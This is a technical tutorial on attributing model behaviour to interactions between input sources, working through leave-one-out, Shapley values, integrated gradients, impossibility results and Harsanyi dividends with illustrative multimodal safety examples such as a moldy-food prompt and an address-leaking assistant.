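# Attributing model behavior when it arises from interactions between input sources

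## What attribution measures and what counts as an interaction

In machine learning, attribution means assigning parts of a model's output to parts of its input. The result is a set of numbers, such as how much each word or image patch raised the score. Engineers use these numbers to debug models, and auditors use them to work out what went wrong. An auditor here is anyone who must establish why a model acted as it did without having built the explanation into it. Most of the familiar methods give each part of the input a single number, which is a problem when no part did much by itself and the behavior appeared only because two parts were present together.

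Suppose a user gives a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, a photograph of moldy food and asks how to prepare and serve it. The model tells the user to scrape off the mold and serve the rest. The same question would be harmless with a photograph of fresh food, and so would a request to describe the moldy food, so it is unclear which input caused the bad answer. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces its experiments with a similar pair of inputs.

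The photograph and the question are two input sources, meaning separable parts of what the model receives. Sources can differ in modality (the kind of input), as these do, but they don't have to. A system prompt and a retrieved document are both text, but they are still two sources, and the same definitions apply.

One could also look for the cause outside the input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, training examples and internal components such as neurons, and argues that all three rely on much the same techniques. The question about the moldy dish concerns the input.

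### Taking inputs away

The usual way to measure an input's effect is to remove it and see how the model's output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found that 26 existing explanation methods work this way. The paper traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, under which, if two cases differ in only one circumstance and the effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or part of the cause.

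Many neural networks require a value in every input slot, so an input often can't simply be removed. Instead, it is masked, or replaced with something meant to carry no information. There is usually more than one way to do this. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) pairs each of eight image conditions with each of three query types, and three of the eight conditions could count as "no image": leaving the image out, sending a blank one, and sending random noise. A model may respond differently to these three.

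A coalition is a subset of the input sources that stays in place while the rest are masked. Two sources, such as an image and a text, have four coalitions (neither, image only, text only, both), and *n* sources have 2ⁿ. The value function gives the model's score for each coalition. Both terms come from cooperative game theory, where a coalition is a group of players and its value is what the group can earn together.

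Choosing a value function means deciding how to mask inputs and what to score. The score might be the probability of a particular answer, its logarithm, or the model's error. Covert and colleagues add a third decision, how to summarize the coalition scores in an explanation. For instance, one can remove inputs one at a time or compute Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the coalitions it could join. For the moldy dish, a reasonable score is the probability that the reply advises serving the food. An auditor can estimate it by sampling many replies for each coalition and counting how many give that advice.

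### The four cells

Here is an illustrative set of scores for the dish.

| | Question masked | Question present |
|---|---|---|
| **Photograph masked** | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Photograph present** | 0.10 | 0.90 |

On its own, the photograph raises the score from 0.05 to 0.10, an effect of 0.05. The question on its own does the same. If the effects simply added up, the two together would bring the score to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. The actual score is 0.90, and the surplus of 0.75 is the interaction:

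$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{image only}) - f(\text{text only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

$$I = 0.90 - 0.10 - 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.75$$

The final term adds back the starting level of 0.05 once. Each single-input score includes that level, so subtracting both scores removes it twice.

This quantity is a second difference, a difference between two differences, and regrouping the terms makes that visible:

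$$I = [f(\text{both}) - f(\text{text only})] - [f(\text{image only}) - f(\text{neither})] = 0.80 - 0.05$$

The first bracket is the effect of the photograph when the question is present, 0.80, and the second is its effect when the question is masked, 0.05. Both are correct measures of how much the photograph mattered, and the interaction is the difference between them, 0.75. Swapping the roles of photograph and question gives the same difference, and the four cells provide no basis for assigning more of it to one input than to the other. Of the total rise of 0.85, the photograph alone accounts for 0.05, the question alone for 0.05, and their interaction for the remaining 0.75.

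A positive interaction is a synergy, in which the inputs have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A negative interaction is a redundancy, which in the standard case means that each input can substitute for the other. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses both terms this way. The next table compares the dish with some other patterns, again using illustrative numbers.

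| Pattern | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pair produces the answer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.75 |
| The text produces it alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Each input adds a share | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Either input is enough | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.85 |
| The image blocks the text | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.85 |

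Four of these patterns have a score of 0.90 when both inputs are present, so you cannot tell them apart by running the model only on the original prompt, however many times you do it.

The terms "superadditive" and "subadditive" are closely related to synergy and redundancy but are more common in neuroscience. A response to combined inputs is superadditive if it exceeds the sum of the responses to each input alone, and subadditive if it is less than that sum. When only the pair produces the answer, 0.90 exceeds 0.10 + 0.10, so the response is superadditive. When either input is enough, 0.90 is well below 0.90 + 0.90, so the response is subadditive. This comparison omits the "neither" cell, which can change the result. When each input adds a share, the interaction is zero, but 0.90 is less than 0.35 + 0.60, so the raw response counts as slightly subadditive. The comparison agrees with the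 interaction if the score with neither input is zero, or if one first subtracts that score from every cell.

Interactions with the same sign can also come from different mechanisms. "Either input is enough" and "the image blocks the text" both have an interaction of −0.85, but the first is substitution, while the second might be a warning label in the photograph that stops the model from giving the bad advice. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, found the same problem with models of tabular data. Oh scores each feature in the four states shown above, with "all the other features" as the second input. In tests where the true mechanism was known, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from blocking (an accuracy of zero). Labels that also used the separate effects identified the two with an accuracy of about 0.75. All four scores are therefore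 worth keeping, not just the interaction computed from them.

### Correlation, joint use and interaction

People often say that two inputs "interact" when they mean something weaker.

An interaction between inputs is a property of the model's function, as Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) stress in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. Their standard example is *f* = 3*x*₁*x*₂, where the effect of changing *x*₁ depends on the value of *x*₂, whether or not the two vary together in the data. People sometimes say "interaction" when they mean that the inputs are correlated. For example, if users mostly photograph spoiled food to ask whether it is still safe to eat, certain images and questions will tend to arrive together because of how users behave, whatever function the model computes.

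Sivill and Flach (2023) compare two functions in *Shapley Sets*. The first is *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃, where *X*₂ is always a fixed multiple of *X*₃, which they call an interaction in the data. The second is *X*₁ + 2*X*₂*X*₃, which they call an interaction in the model. If every input is 1 and masking sets an input to 0, then *X*₂ and *X*₃ in the product function each add nothing alone but add 2 together, so the interaction, measured as a second difference, is 2. In the sum, the second difference is zero however closely the inputs are related.

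However, the choice of value function can make correlation show up as an interaction. If masking replaces a missing input with values that fit the inputs still present, those inputs carry information about the missing one. Fumagalli and colleagues show that even a linear model can then have a nonzero interaction whenever its inputs correlate. The same model has no interaction if the replacement value is fixed.

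The other weaker meaning is that the model uses both inputs. Plenty of models do so without any interaction. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model of text *t* and image *v* additive if it splits into two parts:

$$f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

Write *t*₀ and *v*₀ for the masked text and image, and put this into the second difference:

$$[f_T(t) + f_V(v)] - [f_T(t_0) + f_V(v)] - [f_T(t) + f_V(v_0)] + [f_T(t_0) + f_V(v_0)] = 0$$

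When a model's output is the sum of two parts, one for each input, the interaction term is zero, however complicated the parts are. The simplest example is a linear model trained on concatenated image and text features. Such inputs are complementary: each contributes something the other does not, the model reaches its full score only with both, and the size of each contribution is the same whatever the other input is. When inputs interact, the contribution of one depends on the other.

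Removing one modality at a time will not distinguish the two cases. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) proposes measuring how far the output moves when a neutral reference, such as a blank image, replaces one modality. This is a good test of whether the model relies on that modality. But masking the image lowers the score by 0.30 when each input adds a share and by 0.80 when only the pair produces the answer, and neither drop alone is enough to tell whether the inputs interact, which also requires the scores in the other cells.

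A correct judgment about the dish also does not show that the model combined the photograph and the question, even though the task requires both. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues from which the dish comes. They built 600 groups of four cases, crossing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act. Only the hazardous scene with the request to act is unsafe, so any rule that uses only one modality ranks the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums over a model's internal states, to rank the cases. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on states computed from image and text together put the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups. A second probe used an image state and a text state that the model had computed separately, so its score was additive by construction, and it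 put the unsafe case first in 93.0% of groups. For the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B, the figures were 93.0% and 85.9%.

An additive score can rank a combination of two inputs highest without any interaction between them. Suppose a hazardous scene adds one point and a request to act adds another. The four possible totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the second difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, but the unsafe case, which has both, still scores highest. A cutoff at 1.5 turns the score into a yes-or-no decision that does have an interaction, of 1, so the result depends on which quantity is scored. The joint states still had advantages of 2.8 and 7.1 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as extra predictive value and do not attribute it to any particular mechanism for fusing the modalities.

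A task can also require combining two inputs when the model uses only one. Suppose the model had answered the question about the moldy dish with ordinary serving instructions, and had given the same instructions for a blank image. Whether the answer is dangerous still depends on the photograph and the question together, but the question alone produced it, and the model failed because the photograph had no effect. *EviSafe* (2026), a benchmark that labels each image-text case with the source of the risk and the relation between the two inputs, presents its labels as observable cues in the input, not as the hidden causes of what a model does.

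### Why the remedy depends on the pattern

If the text alone produces the bad answer, an auditor can recommend filtering or rewriting it, which solves the problem. If either input is enough on its own, that fix does nothing, because the score stays at 0.90 until both inputs are removed. If only the pair produces the answer, removing either input works, but it is usually a bad remedy because each is harmless in most of its other uses. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to practice running. The question is fine on a clean walkway, but at the edge of a cliff the model ought to warn the user, so blocking the question would also deny an answer to everyone who asks it on a walkway.

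Checks that look for a harmful input find little when the harm comes from combining inputs, so a safeguard has to examine the combination. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) pairs images and texts that are harmless separately but risky together, such as a view down from a rooftop with a request for encouragement to explore new worlds. The safety filter on Microsoft Azure's GPT-4V service rated 94.76% of the entries safe, and Google's filter for Gemini found negligible harm in 95.96%. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 prompts, across 40 hazard categories, whose full unsafe meaning appears only when text and image are combined.

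Misreading the pattern can also lead people to trust a flawed model. Agarwal describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinician's notes. A standard explanation would produce a heatmap over the cloudy parts of the lungs and, separately, a highlight on the word "cough". Both would look sensible to a doctor even if the model had ignored the X-ray and learned that notes containing "cough" tend to be labeled pneumonia. In that case, masking the X-ray would leave the diagnosis unchanged.

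## How single-source attributions treat a joint effect

In the moldy-dish example, 0.75 of the rise in the score comes from the photograph and the question jointly. A single-source attribution gives one number per input, so it has no entry for this joint effect. Some methods count the effect twice, some omit it, and others divide it between the inputs.

### Leave-one-out removal

The simplest method masks one input, keeps all the others, and records how far the score falls. If *N* is the full set of inputs and *v* is the value function, the result for input *i* is

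$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Masking the photograph of the dish lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10, so leave-one-out attributes 0.80 to the photograph. It also attributes 0.80 to the question. These attributions sum to 1.60, although the two inputs together raised the score by only 0.85. Masking either input removes the interaction of 0.75, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

If either input alone is enough to produce the bad answer, masking one at a time gives both too little credit rather than too much. Masking one input changes nothing while the other is present, so both get zero, and someone who saw only those zeros might conclude that neither contributed to the answer.

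Leave-one-out correctly predicts what happens when you remove one input and keep the rest. It needs only one model run per input, plus one for the full prompt.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, it adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase that each input brings when it arrives:

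$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the increase in score from adding input *i* to the coalition *S*, and *n* is the number of inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random order. An exact calculation requires scoring all 2ⁿ coalitions, which they call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice people sample some of the orders.

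Two inputs have only two orders. If the photograph of the dish comes first, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.10. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is the average:

$$\phi_{\text{photo}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 - 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.425$$

The question also gets 0.425. We can compare the dish example with two other models that also go from 0.05 with neither input to 0.90 with both.

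| Model | Score with either input alone | Interaction | Leave-one-out, per input | Shapley value, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic (the dish) | 0.10 | +0.75 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| Additive | 0.475 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Redundant | 0.90 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.425 |

The Shapley values are identical in all three models. Rearranging the formula for two inputs shows why:

$$\phi_{\text{photo}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\text{photo only}) - f(\text{question only})\big]$$

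The Shapley values depend on the single-input scores only through the difference between them. Raising both scores by the same amount therefore changes the interaction but not the Shapley values.

An auditor who sees 0.425 for the photograph would naturally predict that removing it will lower the score by 0.425, to 0.475. That is right for the additive model. For the synergistic model, the score would actually fall to 0.10, so the auditor would expect the bad answer to remain common and might add unnecessary restrictions. For the redundant model, the score would stay at 0.90, so the auditor would report that removing the photograph had roughly halved the risk when it had no effect.

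The same thing happens with Sivill and Flach's product function, *X*₁ + 2*X*₂*X*₃. If the inputs are independent with mean 0, and all three equal 1 in the case being explained, each gets a Shapley value of 1, although changing *X*₂ or *X*₃ would move the output twice as far as changing *X*₁ by the same amount. *X*₂ and *X*₃ each receive half of their joint term, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that when a term involves three features, each receives a third.

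Many people meet Shapley values through SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if input *i* is present and 0 if it is masked. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values give a sum of this form that meets three requirements: the sum equals the model's output on the full input, absent inputs get zero, and an input's value does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every context. These requirements are reasonable, but they do not make the sum match the model's output when only some of the inputs are present.

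For the dish, the sum predicts 0.05 + 0.425 = 0.475 for the photograph alone, but the model gives 0.10. The gap of 0.375 is half the interaction. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm for estimating Shapley values, fits this sum to the coalition scores by weighted regression. The errors of the fit are therefore evidence of an interaction, but software that reports only the coefficients leaves them out.

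### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input value changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that the gradient at the input can be misleading. They describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x* produced the whole rise.

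Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ (a black image, for instance) to the actual input *x*:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The results sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness that Shapley values also have. Usually, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

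Take the product *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Either input alone gives 0, so the whole output of 1 is interaction. At a fraction α of the way along the line, both inputs equal α. The gradient with respect to *x* is *y*, which is α, and so

$$\text{IG}_x = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same calculation gives ½ for *y*. The sum *x*/2 + *y*/2 would receive the same attributions, although its inputs don't interact.

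Sarpong and Commey work through the same product and then move the baseline to (1, 0). Only *y* then changes along the path, so *x* gets 0 and *y* gets 1. They consider both results valid, but for different comparisons.

The even split also depends on what the function does between the baseline and the input. The function *x*³*y* agrees with *xy* in all four cells, so its Shapley values are still ½ and ½, but integrated gradients assigns ¾ to *x* and ¼ to *y*. Sundararajan and colleagues give the starker example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller number all along the path, while Shapley values give ½ to each. Yet setting *x*₂ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the input is dispensable. They call the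 preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective" and acknowledge in their conclusion that the work does not address interactions between features.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and prove four corrected versions. These theorems use axioms to identify one method among those that give each feature a single number, so they can't restore information that this format leaves out.

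### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Something very like it arises when a model checks whether a caption matches a photograph. Suppose there are only cats and dogs, and the model outputs 1 for a mismatch. The input is a dog photograph with the caption "dog", and masking replaces either part with its cat version. The scores are:

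- cat photograph, caption "cat": 0
- dog photograph, caption "cat": 1
- cat photograph, caption "dog": 1
- dog photograph, caption "dog": 0

The dog photograph raises the score by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so its Shapley value is ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0. The caption's Shapley value is also 0. But changing either input alone flips the answer, and the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Leave-one-out does better here, assigning −1 to each input.

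The zeros depend on the masking method. If masking averages over cats and dogs instead of substituting a cat, the score is 0.5 until the model has both the photograph and the caption, and each gets a Shapley value of −0.25. This probably explains why Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, found that SHAP spread importance across the inputs of an XOR function. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) also obtained Shapley values of 0.265 for each of the two XOR inputs, using a value function based on statistical dependence. Measures that compared one feature at a time with the output detected neither input.

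Non-zero values are an improvement because they identify the right inputs. But an additive model in which each input independently lowers the score by 0.25 would produce the same values.

With three inputs, examining pairs may not reveal the joint effect either. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) shows that averaging a three-input XOR over any one input leaves a constant, so no pair has an effect of its own and the whole signal appears only when all three inputs are present.

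### A test on networks with known logic

The examples so far are tiny functions with hand-chosen scores. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested whether trained networks show the same problems. A saliency method is an attribution method that scores each part of the input, often to draw a heatmap.

The study used 21 datasets built from logical AND, OR and XOR rules, so the researchers knew which inputs each answer required. Most datasets also contained irrelevant inputs, which a sensible explanation should rank below every needed input. The researchers tested 14 saliency methods, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on convolutional networks and transformers. They trained 404,880 networks, including those retrained on masked data to check how much information the explanations had kept. The main analysis used only networks that reached 100% accuracy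 on test data.

No method consistently captured all the relevant information in any of the logical settings. Integrated gradients had the lowest error rate on the most direct measure, but it still ranked at least one needed input below an irrelevant one in about 26% of cases, averaged over the two answer classes. KernelSHAP did so in about 45% of cases, and the worst method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, did so in 53%. All the methods performed poorly on XOR.

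Some of these errors may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods. A network can classify every case correctly while its numerical output still changes slightly with an irrelevant input, and an attribution method may be right to reflect that change. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this limitation. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often the methods misdescribe a network, but an auditor who takes a high score to mean that an input was needed for the answer would be wrong about as often whether the error came from the network or the method.

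Schwenke and Atzmueller doubt that XOR matters much in ordinary use. An object in an image is usually a combination of parts (AND) that can take many forms (OR), and one part rarely rules out another. The presence of a dog, for example, doesn't mean there is no cat. They make a similar argument about text and suggest that this is why many saliency methods work reasonably well in practice. KernelSHAP had its best average rank on the datasets that mixed AND and OR.

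This argument rests on plausibility, without a count of how often XOR occurs in real models. It also seems weaker for inputs from several sources, because common tasks such as checking a caption against a photograph, or one document against another, depend on whether the two agree. Even an AND-like interaction, as in the dish example, was enough to produce the auditor's false prediction.

### The impossibility theorem

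Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise or lower the predicted chance of default. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses.

The theorem has four conditions:

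- The method is complete, so its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear. In this paper, that means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behavior in question with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

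SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Write "specificity" for the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and "sensitivity" for the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin flip achieves a total of 1, so no such rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

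The proof constructs a model with any chosen local behavior and any chosen attribution. Near the input, the model behaves as the hypothesis requires. Farther away, but still where the model's output affects the comparison with the baseline, the proof changes that output just enough to produce the chosen attribution. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even though one rises with the feature near the input and the other falls.

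This construction needs only one feature, so the problem comes from completeness rather than interactions. Completeness requires the attribution to account for the whole distance from the baseline, when the user is asking about a small region. Interactions add a separate problem. The theorem also assumes inputs that can take a range of values, so it doesn't strictly cover the dish, where each source is either present or masked. The table of three models shows the equivalent for that case, since the models have identical Shapley values but give three different results when the photograph is removed.

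A worst-case theorem does not rule out that attribution methods work better on models produced by ordinary training, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting the direction of a change and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to a feature at all. Simpler local methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

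Despite this result, most attribution methods recover a linear model correctly, and gradients reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also test the change directly, although this can take many runs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a given small effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. With two sources that are each either present or masked, there are only four combinations to score, so the auditor could have tested the effect of removing the photograph directly.

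Other researchers have tried to avoid such results by changing what an attribution must do. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that assigning one number to each feature fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for attributions that score groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of others.

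### What first-order methods are still good for

First-order methods, which score inputs one at a time, often find which inputs are involved. Shapley values can do this because an input that never changes the score of any coalition gets exactly zero. If the calculation is exact, a non-zero value therefore means that the input changed the score of at least one coalition. However, an input can change a score and still get a value of zero, as the cat-and-dog example shows.

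Oh found this pattern in a synthetic test where two features, *x*₃ and *x*₄, acted together. SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) both identified the two features as important, but neither showed whether they mattered separately or in combination.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes an XOR-like task with three measured features. Two each contain a signal mixed with shared noise, and the third contains only the noise. The label depends on the two signals. LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients all give the third feature substantial importance, which the paper counts as a false positive because that feature carries no information about the label by itself. But the best classifier uses it to cancel the noise in the other two, so the attribution is correct for an auditor who wants to know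 what the model computes. It would be wrong only if read as evidence that the feature predicts the label by itself.

Single-source scores for one input may contain little information about how its parts combine, but the way those scores vary with context across many inputs contains some. Besides their main test, Schwenke and Atzmueller built simple classifiers from averaged saliency scores and measured how often these matched the network's answer. With KernelSHAP, a classifier that used a score for each input value matched about 51% of the time. Averaging the same scores over pairs of values that occurred together raised this to 67%.

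For two inputs, an even simpler method is to compute both leave-one-out and Shapley values. Leave-one-out includes the whole interaction and the Shapley value includes half, so the difference between them is half the interaction. For the dish, this is 0.80 − 0.425 = 0.375, and doubling it gives back 0.75. The difference is also half the interaction in the additive model (zero), the redundant model (−0.425) and the cat-and-dog example (−1). With more inputs, the difference combines every interaction that involves the input in question, and positive and negative ones can cancel. A large difference is a reason to test particular combinations, but a difference of zero doesn't rule out interactions.

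## Interaction indices and how they divide credit

An interaction index assigns a number to each group of inputs for their joint effect, and usually to each input alone as well. With two inputs there is only one pair, so most indices report the same interaction. With three or more, the joint effect of a pair can depend on which other inputs are present, and three inputs can have an effect that no two of them have. The indices differ in how they summarize these effects in a short list of numbers.

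This section uses the same example for every index. Suppose a company's assistant reveals a customer's home address only when three sources are present: a system prompt that lets it discuss deliveries, a retrieved record that contains the address, and a user's question about a parcel. The score is 1 if the reply contains the address and 0 if it doesn't. Masking one or more sources reduces the score to 0, so the full coalition has a value of 1 and the other seven coalitions have a value of 0.

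### The Harsanyi dividend

The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition is its value minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. The game theorist John Harsanyi described it in 1963. You calculate dividends starting with the smallest coalition. For the moldy dish, the empty coalition has a dividend of 0.05, which is its score. The photograph and the question each have a dividend of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The pair's dividend is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.75, which is the interaction calculated earlier from the four cells.

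The general formula adds and subtracts the scores of all the subsets of a coalition *S*, with signs that alternate by size:

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

In the address example, the dividend of all three sources together is 1 and every other dividend is 0, which describes the rule exactly.

Adding the dividends back together gives the original scores:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T)$$

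The dividends of *S* and all its smaller subsets add up to the score of *S*, because the dividend of *S* is defined as its score minus the dividends of those smaller subsets. In *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens treat the scores and the dividends as two representations of the same function, since either list is enough to calculate the other. Mathematicians call the conversion the Möbius transform.

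There is little room for argument about this full list. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that only one method of scoring every possible group meets four conditions, and it produces the dividends:

- The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- A group gets zero if one of its members has no effect on the model.
- Adding a function in which a group has no interaction leaves that group's score unchanged.
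- A group gets zero if changing its members has no effect while every other input is at its baseline value.

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) lists seven axioms from game theory that the dividend satisfies at once, including those that the shorter indices below cannot all satisfy together.

The drawback is that *n* sources have 2ⁿ dividends. Twenty sources have 1,048,576, compared with 211 numbers for a constant, the single inputs and the pairs. Estimation errors also accumulate. If each score has an independent error of the same typical size, a three-source dividend combines eight scores, and its typical error is about 2.8 times that of a single score. A ten-source dividend combines 1,024 scores, and its typical error is 32 times that of a single score.

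Even a very simple rule can have a long list of non-zero dividends. If any one of 20 inputs is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, every non-empty group has a dividend of +1 when its size is odd and −1 when its size is even. An auditor would have over a million non-zero dividends for this rule.

Most shorter explanations can be understood as policies for distributing dividends, which is how Lundstrom and Razaviyayn analyze them. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group, so the three sources in the address example get 1/3 each. This seems to match how people share credit. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) told 34 people that a patient's risk of a disease rose from 20 to 80 when the patient had both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms.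 The most common answer was an equal split. Indices that report pairs also need a policy for the dividends of groups larger than two.

### Dividends and second differences

Some papers use "Harsanyi dividend" for any second difference between two inputs. Strictly, the two are the same only when every other input is masked. Write δ for the second difference of inputs *i* and *j*, measured while a set *T* of other inputs is present:

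$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

Grabisch and colleagues show that this equals the pair's dividend plus the dividends of all the larger groups that the pair forms with members of *T*:

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} a(\{i,j\} \cup L)$$

In the address example, the prompt and the record have a dividend of 0, which is their second difference when the question is masked. When the question is present, their second difference is 1, all of which comes from the three-way dividend. Recording that 1 as the pair's dividend and then adding the three-way dividend would count the same effect twice.

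The set *T* is the context in which the pair is tested. The Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Banzhaf indices all score a pair by averaging its second difference over contexts, but they weight the contexts differently.

### Why the Shapley axioms allow more than one index

Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value for single inputs, and each has a version for groups. Linearity means the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Symmetry means interchangeable inputs get equal scores. Under the dummy axiom, an input that never changes the output gets a score of zero, as does every group containing it. Efficiency, the game-theory name for completeness, requires all the scores to add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out group versions like these and notes that the familiar axioms are the special case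 in which every group has one member.

The address rule illustrates why the single-input version has only one solution. Symmetry makes the three numbers equal and efficiency makes them sum to 1, so each must be 1/3. The same reasoning works for any rule that requires a certain group to be complete, with the dummy axiom giving zero to everything outside the group. Every value function is a weighted sum of such rules, with the dividends as weights, so linearity determines the solution for all other value functions.

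Now let the explanation include pairs. Symmetry still gives the three inputs a common score, *q*, and the three pairs a common score, *p*. Efficiency then requires

$$3q + 3p = 1$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. Its solutions include *q* = 0 with *p* = 1/3, *q* = −1/6 with *p* = 1/2, and *q* = 1/3 with *p* = 0, which ignores interactions altogether. An extra condition is needed to choose between them, and the rival indices use different conditions. Some of them also drop efficiency.

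### The Shapley interaction index

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, keep linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and add a recursive axiom that derives the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones. The result is the Shapley interaction index. For a pair, it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\delta_{ij}(T)$$

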